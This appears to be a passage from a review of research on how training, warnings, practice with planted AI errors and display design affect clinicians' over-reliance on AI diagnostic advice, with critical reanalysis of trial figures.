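
Telling clinicians about the problem is the simplest remedy because it leaves the software and the daily routine unchanged. A hospital can teach its staff how AI systems fail, teach them about confirmation bias, or add a warning to the screen. Each relies on people remembering what they were told and applying it to the right case.

### A 20-hour course for physicians

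Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, so it was much more relevant to the task than a general introduction to AI would have been.

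Between June and August 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

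The score covered reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis alone was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

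These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Part of the loss may also have come from physicians who noticed an error and then distrusted sound advice in a later case.

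The trial shows that physicians can complete a fairly long course on evaluating AI output and still be misled by it. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, leaving no untrained physicians for comparison. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If they would have lost the same 14 points, it achieved nothing, and if they would have lost only 10, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with ChatGPT.

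An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. Sixty physicians took a course that included training on language models, and the researchers then gave half of them access to one. Those with access scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. The abstract presents this as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but both groups had taken the course, so the difference measures the value of having the model.

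The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must have overruled or left out some of its correct answers, although the scoring also rewards thorough written answers, which a language model produces easily. Trained physicians therefore seem to have followed bad advice in one trial and underused good advice in the other.

### Comparing trained and untrained people

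Medical schools have started to teach this subject but have little evidence on how to do it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise. According to the paper, research on automation bias at this stage of medical training remains limited.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they make mistakes and how to check and improve a prompt. The other 40 did not. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

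| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The trained pupils accepted good prompts 22.9 percentage points more often than poor ones, compared with 12.5 points for untrained pupils. The larger gap is consistent with better discrimination, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The trained pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answer was correct did depend significantly more on the quality of the prompt, and their final scores were modestly higher.

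Practical constraints weaken the comparison. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. If those pupils were less motivated than the rest, the trained group would look better than it should. The results on follow-up questions and on judging answers also come only from cases where a pupil accepted the suggested prompt. Trained pupils rejected more of the poor prompts, so the two groups may not have judged comparable answers.

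A randomised experiment with older pupils was less encouraging. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some final-year pupils a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, but pupils who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations.

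The pupils who read the text thus became more sceptical but no better at spotting errors. The workshop may have worked better because it lasted longer and let pupils practise on real chatbot answers, whereas the text only gave them information. The tasks also differed. A pupil can see that a prompt lacks a detail by comparing it with the exercise, but more or less has to solve a puzzle to recognise a wrong answer to it.

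Many evaluations of AI courses ask people how much they have learned, which is easier than testing what they do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), US adults who acted as a language model being trained then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Their trust in AI fell by 0.43 points and the control group's by 0.37, perhaps because the material for both groups discussed AI's limitations. A higher literacy rating is weak evidence that people are protected against bias. Neither the French pupils' views of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits reliably predicted how they used the chatbot.

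Comparisons between professions are even weaker evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the United States Military Academy are less prone to automation bias than the general public, and attributes this partly to training. But the academy selects its students, and they may have differed from the public before their training began.

### Warnings about AI errors

A warning takes seconds to read, so a hospital could show one to every user. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning would prevent the errors they found in earlier experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants again classified images of dark and light cells, first with a fictitious AI that was always wrong about one type of image and then without it.

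The first experiment used 175 university students with an average age of 18.5, and the other two used 198 and 243 people recruited online. None of the participants were clinicians. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. In the later experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the images that the AI always got wrong. Where results for false positives and false negatives were reported separately, it gives their average.

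| Experiment and message | With AI advice | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that developers should emphasise an AI's error rate over its accuracy. The results were in that direction, but the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy rate did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The experiment therefore gives some support for telling users about errors, but much less for the idea that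 the wording of the figure matters.

Participants who received no figure followed the AI's wrong advice the most, even though they also made the most accurate estimate of its error rate (22.3%, compared with an actual rate of 16.7%). This suggests that people can know roughly how often a system fails without recognising individual failures.

The second and third experiments used the same warning. It cut errors by almost half in one and made hardly any difference in the other while the AI was giving advice. Weighted by number of participants, the average error rate across the two experiments was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. People who never saw AI advice misclassified 4% of the same images. By this rough calculation, the warning removed a little over a quarter of the errors that the AI caused.

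The warning seems to have worked better once the AI was gone, when the combined error rates were about 14% with the warning and 26% without it. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped people avoid acquiring the AI's bias. They point out that in the third experiment, warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had worked alone, while unwarned participants did. This evidence is indirect because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The warning did not detectably stop participants from extending the AI's error to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

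The control groups in the later experiments read that such systems can help to reduce human error, which is a mild recommendation of the AI. The warned groups read the same sentence followed by the caution. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding a caution to a recommendation. This is quite realistic, because hospitals and vendors usually introduce a system by describing its benefits.

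Warned participants did not make noticeably more mistakes on the images where the AI was right, but the task was too easy to show the harm of distrust. People working alone classified nearly every image correctly, so ignoring the AI would not have made a participant less accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence that the warning made participants better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. A radiologist looking for a faint tumour could become less accurate by ignoring the AI, because some of its correct marks show things that the radiologist would have missed. Vicente and Matute caution that warnings can produce excessive distrust, even where an AI outperforms people.

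A warning also doesn't reduce the effort of checking, which a clinician with a long list of scans has to make for every scan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling material. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had favourable attitudes to AI, which a warning might change.

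### Training against confirmation bias itself

Warnings and AI courses mostly address people's trust in the machine rather than in their own first diagnosis. Psychologists have tried to reduce confirmation bias directly, and some of their results are better than those for AI warnings.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people a single training session, either a computer game or an instructional video. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, including the belief that one is less biased than other people. The other experiment covered three different biases, including anchoring. Across both experiments, the games reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times.

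The video results better indicate what instruction alone can do, because the games added practice and personal feedback. An effect that lasts two months is impressive for a single session. But the participants took written tests of the same biases they had just learned about, and recognising a familiar kind of test question is much easier than noticing one's own bias. The experiments also compared one form of training with another, so repeated testing may account for some of the improvement.

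Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed the first of these problems in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave one of the games to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which the evidence at hand seemed to support going ahead and the evidence against it was easy to overlook. Nobody told them that the case was related to the training. Some students took the training before the case and others after it, because their timetables differed.

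Students who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. If 60 of every 100 untrained students chose it, for example, about 43 of every 100 trained students would. Their written answers suggested that they had reasoned less selectively. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a new problem without a reminder. However, it comes from one decision in one case, and the timetable did not assign students truly at random. The students had no AI advice, so it is unclear whether the same training would make a doctor question a diagnosis after an AI had agreed with it.

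### Bias awareness or clinical knowledge

Results in medical education have been poorer. Teachers have tried "cognitive forcing strategies", rules that make clinicians interrupt their first line of thought, such as always looking for a second fracture after finding one. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, compared medical students who learned such strategies during an emergency medicine placement with students who did not. The 191 students then diagnosed cases designed to trigger particular biases, and the training did not reduce errors.

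*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a checklist, which also did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. The checklist put questions to users that are sensible to ask before accepting an AI's agreement: how sure they were, what information was lacking, what would follow if the opposite were true and what the worst case might be.

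The business case may have been easier to solve with general advice, because a student could find the better solution by asking what the data left out. Medical students who ask what else could explain a headache also need to know of another disease that fits, such as giant cell arteritis, and how it would differ from the first.

Some researchers would rather teach clinical knowledge. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), Norman and colleagues argue that teaching doctors to recognise biases has not reduced errors, while helping them reorganise what they know about diseases has had small but consistent benefits. Mamede and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *"Immunising" physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. Physicians who had studied the features that distinguish similar diseases were less susceptible to availability bias, the tendency to favour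 a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, such as one the doctor has seen recently.

Biases are also hard to recognise. Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked physicians to identify biases in descriptions of how other doctors had reached a diagnosis. The physicians often disagreed about which biases were present, and found about twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong. If physicians need to know the outcome to see the bias, a lesson on bias will be of limited use to a doctor who doesn't yet know that the diagnosis is wrong.

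Those who favour teaching about bias can reply that doctors often have the knowledge and don't use it. The Deusto experiments support this, at least for errors that AI causes. The participants knew the rule for classifying the cells, had passed a practice test on it and made almost no mistakes when working alone. In the third experiment, they misclassified about a third of the critical images when the screen showed wrong advice. More knowledge of cells would hardly have helped them. Similarly, the mammogram readers who missed cancers that the software had left unmarked had found many of those cancers without it.

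The two kinds of teaching may therefore help with different errors. Clinical knowledge should help most when the doctor and the AI have both missed the correct diagnosis, because someone has to think of it. Awareness of bias could help more when the doctor would have been right alone and only needs a reason to keep looking. The null results in medical education mostly concern the first kind of error, or at least errors that doctors made with no AI to mislead them, so they don't settle whether teaching about automation bias would help with the second.

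Neither side of this dispute emphasises knowledge of where a particular AI system fails. Participants in the Deusto experiments were warned in general terms that an AI could be wrong, but not that this one was always wrong about images with a small majority of one colour. Had they known that, they could have rejected its advice on those images and accepted it on the rest. Hospitals could give clinicians similar information if they knew, for example, which types of tumour their software tended to miss. This information would improve discrimination directly, but it would go out of date with each new version of the software and cover only the failures already found.

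### What regulators and health services ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act treats awareness of automation bias as part of human oversight. According to Vicente and Matute's summary of the 2024 text, developers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their strengths and limitations, interpret their output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 14 does not mention confirmation bias.

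Vicente and Matute also report criticism that such legislation doesn't define which competencies overseers need or what counts as adequate supervision. In their third experiment, warned participants followed the AI's wrong advice about as often as unwarned ones. This gives reason to doubt that an on-screen warning would be enough, although a developer could perhaps argue that it keeps users aware of over-reliance.

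The requirements for high-risk systems will also apply later than planned. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 4 of the 2024 text separately required organisations that develop or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Hospitals that planned courses around the original wording therefore need to check it against the amended Act.

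Training in the rules on AI might make clinicians more careful, but the evidence is thin. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one hospital centre in Romania. Those who knew more about AI law were more likely to follow procedure when using a warning system. Earlier training in AI governance was also linked to following procedure, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for legal knowledge, and it was not statistically significant after a further correction. The survey measured everything at one time, so nurses who were already careful may have taken more interest in the rules. Following procedure also does not show that a nurse can recognise wrong advice from the system.

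Health Education England's guidance goes further than the AI Act by saying that clinicians should learn to recognise confirmation bias, rejection bias and alert fatigue in themselves. Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring a system's alerts after too many false ones. The guidance says this should be a key focus of training, and describes understanding of such biases as a gap in current clinical education. It predates most of these trials. Its last review was in April 2023, and the next was due a year later.

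The guidance describes an experienced clinician's critical eye as vital to patient safety, but warns that training could make clinicians so critical that the benefits of AI are lost. It adds that software design alone may not be enough, because showing the AI's advice later may increase rejection bias, which teaching may then have to address. The people interviewed for the guidance thought clinicians' attitudes to AI would be hard to change, except after a system had performed badly or there had been a clinical incident.

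## Practice with AI errors and feedback

Training can also let clinicians experience an AI system's failures without risk to a patient. Trainees work with a system that sometimes gives wrong advice, and then learn which advice was wrong.

### Why a failure might teach more than a warning

If an AI system is wrong in 1 case in 20 and checking its advice takes a minute, a doctor who checks every case spends about 20 minutes for each error found, and 19 of those 20 checks only show that the advice was right. Skipping the check saves a minute each time, and usually nothing goes wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop. Correct advice builds trust, which leads to less checking, and when nothing bad happens, less checking seems justified. They compare this to what other researchers have called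 "learned carelessness".

A run of correct advice is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that is wrong 5% of the time will still give 20 correct answers in a row about 36% of the time, so a doctor who has seen 20 correct answers can't conclude that it never fails. A single failure is enough to show that it can. Manzey and colleagues expected failures to affect people more than successes do.

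However, the user has to find out about the failure, and participants in the Deusto experiments received no such feedback. Feedback on each case can also show trainees which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong, such as patients with metal implants. This would help them tell correct outputs from wrong ones, whereas a general warning may only make them more cautious.

### Failures in a simulated control room

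Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this kind of practice with engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. If they ordered the wrong repair, the fault remained, so they could discover the mistake.

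*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes the group's first experiment, in which a diagnostic aid gave some participants false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants in this experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the later test, mostly without checking it properly. The practice clearly improved checking, but the evidence that it kept people from following wrong advice was indirect.

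Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure. They told all 23 participants in their analysis that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

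| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missed fault. By the second, the group without practice had almost caught up, so they seem to have learned much the same lesson from one failure during the test. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference of 80% to 18% is hard to dismiss.

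The practice did not help with false diagnoses. Before the aid's first failure in the test, both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of all participants followed it, even though they had already seen it miss two faults during the test. The rate was almost the same in both groups. Participants had learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training must include failures of every main function. For mammography software, this would mean practising with unmarked cancers as well as false marks.

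#### Does it stop people from following wrong advice?

Manzey and colleagues tested this more directly with 88 students. All had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and had heard that it was not perfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received a series of correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 who had experienced the early failure followed this final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

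An earlier report of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010), shows how these errors depended on the number of correct diagnoses in between.

| Participants who followed the last, wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all the benefit came from the short series. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one person, so the experiment is weak evidence of lasting protection against wrong advice. It also doesn't support the idea that a longer run of correct advice makes people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, since participants without an early failure made fewer errors after the longer series than after the short one. There were so few errors that either pattern could be due to chance.

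The effect on checking lasted longer. Across the two-hour session, participants who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered over about the next hour, but never reached the other group's level.

Some people checked the right information and still missed the error. In this experiment and an earlier one in the same paper, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. When Manzey and colleagues questioned five of these people immediately afterwards, four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. In the earlier experiment, people who caught the error had spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid. Training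 that rewards people for opening every image or test result could therefore teach them to click through without thinking. Asking them what each result implies about the diagnosis would be better.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is reasonable if it means training can't eliminate the bias, since people in all these experiments still followed wrong advice after practice. But an early failure reduced the number who did, at least in the short term.

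Checking was also relatively easy in the simulation. Most faults had symptoms that clearly identified them, and a student could see these in two to four readings. By contrast, a radiologist who doubts the AI may look at the same shadow again and remain unsure.

### Choosing examples that show where the AI fails

The Berlin students learned from whatever failures the experimenters had chosen. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way for a computer to choose the examples. It starts with past cases whose right answers are known, and uses an estimate of how often the person would be wrong on each one. It then labels each case with the better choice:

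follow the AI if the person's expected error ≥ the AI's expected error; otherwise, rely on the person

The method assumes that people decide whether to follow the AI by recalling similar cases they have learned from. If they recall none, they fall back on a general habit, such as following the AI only when they feel unsure. Each teaching example therefore changes what a person does in similar cases, and the computer searches for the example that would prevent the most errors.

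Suppose a doctor's current habits would lead to 12 errors in a set of past scans. An example showing that the AI fails on scans with metal implants would reduce this to 8, while one showing that it is good at detecting faint calcium deposits would reduce it to 9. The computer selects the implant example, recalculates and looks for the next one. It also sets the range of scans each lesson covers. If the AI does well on many scans with implants, a narrower group would make a better lesson.

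The learner answers each example and then sees how both they and the AI did. The software shows what the surrounding cases have in common, and the learner writes down a rule about when to trust the AI in cases like these. Writing the rule is meant to help the learner remember it.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on online workers who answered questions about written passages. About half of those who took the training correctly identified where the AI tended to fail, and those who did performed better afterwards. Learning this may not have caused the improvement, because more careful workers would probably both notice the pattern and answer more questions correctly. The other half missed the main lesson even though the examples were chosen to teach it. A clinical course could test whether trainees can say where the AI tends to fail before it lets them finish.

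In a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), the effect of training depended on the task. People answering exam-style questions with an AI got about 75% right with or without the training. When looking for traffic lights in road images, trained participants relied on the AI 9% more than untrained ones. This kind of practice can therefore increase reliance as well as reduce it, which would suit clinicians who reject too much good advice, like the dermatologists who seldom let the AI correct them.

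The method doesn't address errors that the clinician and the AI share. If both are wrong about a patient, choosing between their answers can't help, so there is no basis for selecting that case for teaching. The rule above would even label the case "follow the AI", because the two expected errors are equal.

### Practising the diagnosis instead

Trainees can also practise diagnosis itself until a misleading suggestion no longer sways them. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tried this with 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil, in an experiment that did not involve AI (*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 2020).

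In a two-hour session, the residents practised on written cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. After choosing a diagnosis, they listed the findings for and against it, and any expected findings that were absent. They did the same for the alternatives and noted which findings best separated the diseases. Then they compared their work with tables that experts had completed, and underlined what they had overlooked.

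A week later, in what looked like a separate study, the residents judged how likely some given diagnoses were to be correct. One of these diagnoses was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed six new patients, three with diseases that resemble inflammatory bowel disease and three with diseases that resemble viral hepatitis. Neither of those two was ever the right answer, but a resident who had just seen one might think of it. The table shows average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

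| | Had just seen a similar disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had practised on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Having just seen a similar disease hardly affected residents' scores on the diseases they had practised, but appeared to lower their scores on the others by 12 points. Mamede and colleagues reported a 17-point drop for residents who had practised on the other group of diseases, but that figure compares 0.24 with 0.41, so it also includes whatever they gained from practice on the cases without the misleading cue. The main result is still convincing, because the researchers assigned both the practice and the misleading disease at random. When residents had just seen a similar disease, those who had practised scored 16 points higher (95% confidence interval 5 to 27).

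Wrong AI advice might act like the misleading disease in this experiment. If the AI suggests hepatitis, the doctor thinks of hepatitis and may overlook a finding that points to another disease. Practice in distinguishing hepatitis from similar diseases would then make that finding harder to miss. This could help even when the doctor's first judgment was also hepatitis, because noticing the finding would prompt the doctor to reconsider, even though the AI agreed.

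Such practice would help a doctor catch an AI's error only if the error fell within a group of diseases the doctor had practised, since the benefit didn't appear to carry over from jaundice to diarrhoea. The finding that separates the diseases would also have to be in the notes or visible on the scan, and the doctor would have to look for it after seeing the advice. The mammogram readers who missed unmarked cancers might not have benefited, because knowing how to interpret a tumour wouldn't have helped them if they never looked at it.

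AI advice also differs from a recently seen disease because it is real evidence about the patient. The residents lost nothing by ignoring the earlier case, but a doctor who ignores the AI will sometimes reject a correct diagnosis. A trial of this practice with AI would therefore have to include both correct and incorrect advice.

### Planted errors and disagreement logs in hospitals

Researchers measuring clinicians' errors have already built much of the material for such training. In the mammography experiment led by Pesapane, AuntMinnieEurope reports, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category without telling the six radiologists. The changed recommendations were wrong but still plausible. A course could use the same mammograms and reveal after each one whether the AI had been right and what the radiologist had missed.

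Practising on many AI errors could teach trainees to distrust the AI in general. They could start with frequent errors to learn what errors look like, then practise on a realistic mix of correct and incorrect outputs.

Current ideas for residency training are mostly proposals. AuntMinnieEurope's report mentions structured teaching about common AI failures and teaching based on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) also recommends targeted training for breast radiologists. Pesapane suggests that residents write one line whenever they overrule the AI or accept its answer over their own. He argues that after a year this log would show them where the tool fails in their own department, which they can't learn from any published study. He does not report a test of this idea.

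A log of disagreements costs little, uses real patients and covers the errors of the system that the hospital has. But it is only useful as feedback if someone finds out who was right. For example, the AI may mark a shadow that the radiologist dismisses, and the patient goes home without a biopsy. Unless someone follows up that patient, the radiologist may count the case as an AI error, and after a year the log could confirm what the radiologist already thought of the software.

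### Errors on which clinician and AI agree

Even a carefully kept log leaves out cases in which the clinician and the AI made the same mistake. In the earlier example with shared blind spots, the log would contain only 5 of the AI's 15 errors per 100 patients, and residents who learned from it would become too confident when the AI agreed with them.

Outcome data can reveal some of these errors. In breast screening, for example, a hospital can look up women who developed cancer after a normal result and show their earlier mammograms to the radiologists who originally read them. This feedback may take years, and it covers only patients whose cancer was later diagnosed. Radiologists would also need to see similar mammograms from women who stayed healthy, or they might learn to call back too many patients.

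A hospital could also audit a random sample of the cases on which clinician and AI agreed. In the example, a sample of 20 of the 85 agreed cases would contain two or three errors on average, which is enough to learn from. Auditing cancer screening is much harder because cancer is rare. In a randomised trial that Conti and colleagues describe, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard double reading. If reader and AI both missed a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 mammograms they called normal, an audit of 500 of those mammograms would have about a 61% chance of finding no missed cancers, and the hospital would need to audit about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor also needs better information than the first reader had, such as a later scan or a biopsy.

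Training can expose people to these rare errors more often than ordinary work does. A hospital could run its AI on old cases with known outcomes, select those that both the AI and the original doctor got wrong, and mix them with ordinary cases. Trainees would record a first judgment, see the AI's advice, and then learn the correct answer. Some would make the same mistake as the AI and find that they were wrong even though it had agreed with them.

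### When the model changes

Practice with one version of an AI system may not prepare people for the next. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that people need to update their understanding whenever the AI changes, but their method assumes the AI stays the same. If a new version no longer fails on scans with implants but starts missing small tumours in dense breast tissue, a radiologist trained on the old version will reject good advice about the implants and accept bad advice about the tumours, and could do worse than with no training.

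Pesapane warns that a tool can become less accurate after installation, even without an update and without any sign, and that it may perform differently on another population.

The Berlin results make it doubtful that trainees would keep even a general habit of checking, because people who had learned that the aid's alarm could fail were no more careful about its diagnosis. A hospital would therefore need to run each new version on its collection of old cases, compare the errors with those of the previous version and retrain staff where they differ. This is feasible for software that the hospital installs itself, but harder with a language model that its developer can update at any time, possibly without telling the hospital.

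## Changing what is shown and when

A change to the display reaches everyone who uses the software, including people who missed the training or have forgotten it. Designers can change when the AI's advice appears, what accompanies it and whether it appears at all.

### Four displays for skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several of these choices together. In one experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 images of moles and decided whether each was melanoma or harmless. The AI classified 10 of the images correctly and 2 incorrectly. Each participant saw one of four displays, chosen at random. The simplest gave only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. The others added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

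| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the gap between the two cases was significantly wider with written explanations (34.5 points, compared with 23.2).

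This is less surprising given how the researchers produced the explanations. One model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V was then given that diagnosis and told to explain it. Nobody asked GPT-4V whether the diagnosis was right, so it supplied reasons for the wrong ones too. For a harmless but irregular mole that the first model had called melanoma, it wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can look like this, but most lay people wouldn't.

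The written explanations still raised average accuracy the most, because the AI was usually right. The gain was 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone, although this difference could be due to chance. At the rates in the table, the explanations would do worse than the diagnosis alone only if the AI was wrong about more than 42% of the images. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore choose the display that does the most harm when the AI is wrong.

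### Did the physicians resist the errors?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of viewing 12 images of skin diseases and typing up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about roughly four images in five. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and its advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays.

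The researchers concluded that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department at Columbia University, describes their expertise as a firewall. However, physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Each physician saw about two or three images on which the AI was wrong. If they were right about 11.5% of those when working alone, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 correct diagnoses across the whole group. About half of the physicians saw the AI's advice before giving any diagnosis, so the number of correct first diagnoses at risk was probably closer to 22, divided among four displays.

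Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. For example, a physician might first suspect eczema, then change to psoriasis because the AI suggests it, when the patient has a skin lymphoma. The physician has followed wrong advice, but the score stays at zero. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been more informative.

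Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, to allow for its difficulty. They classed people as "deferential" if all their correct answers were on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment, the share classed as deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of being wrong on every image the AI got wrong, and so of being classed as deferential. Less skilled people are more likely to be classed this way even if they defer no more than anyone else.

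The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. This measure would produce that result whether or not the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray, as Xu warns in Zewe's MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

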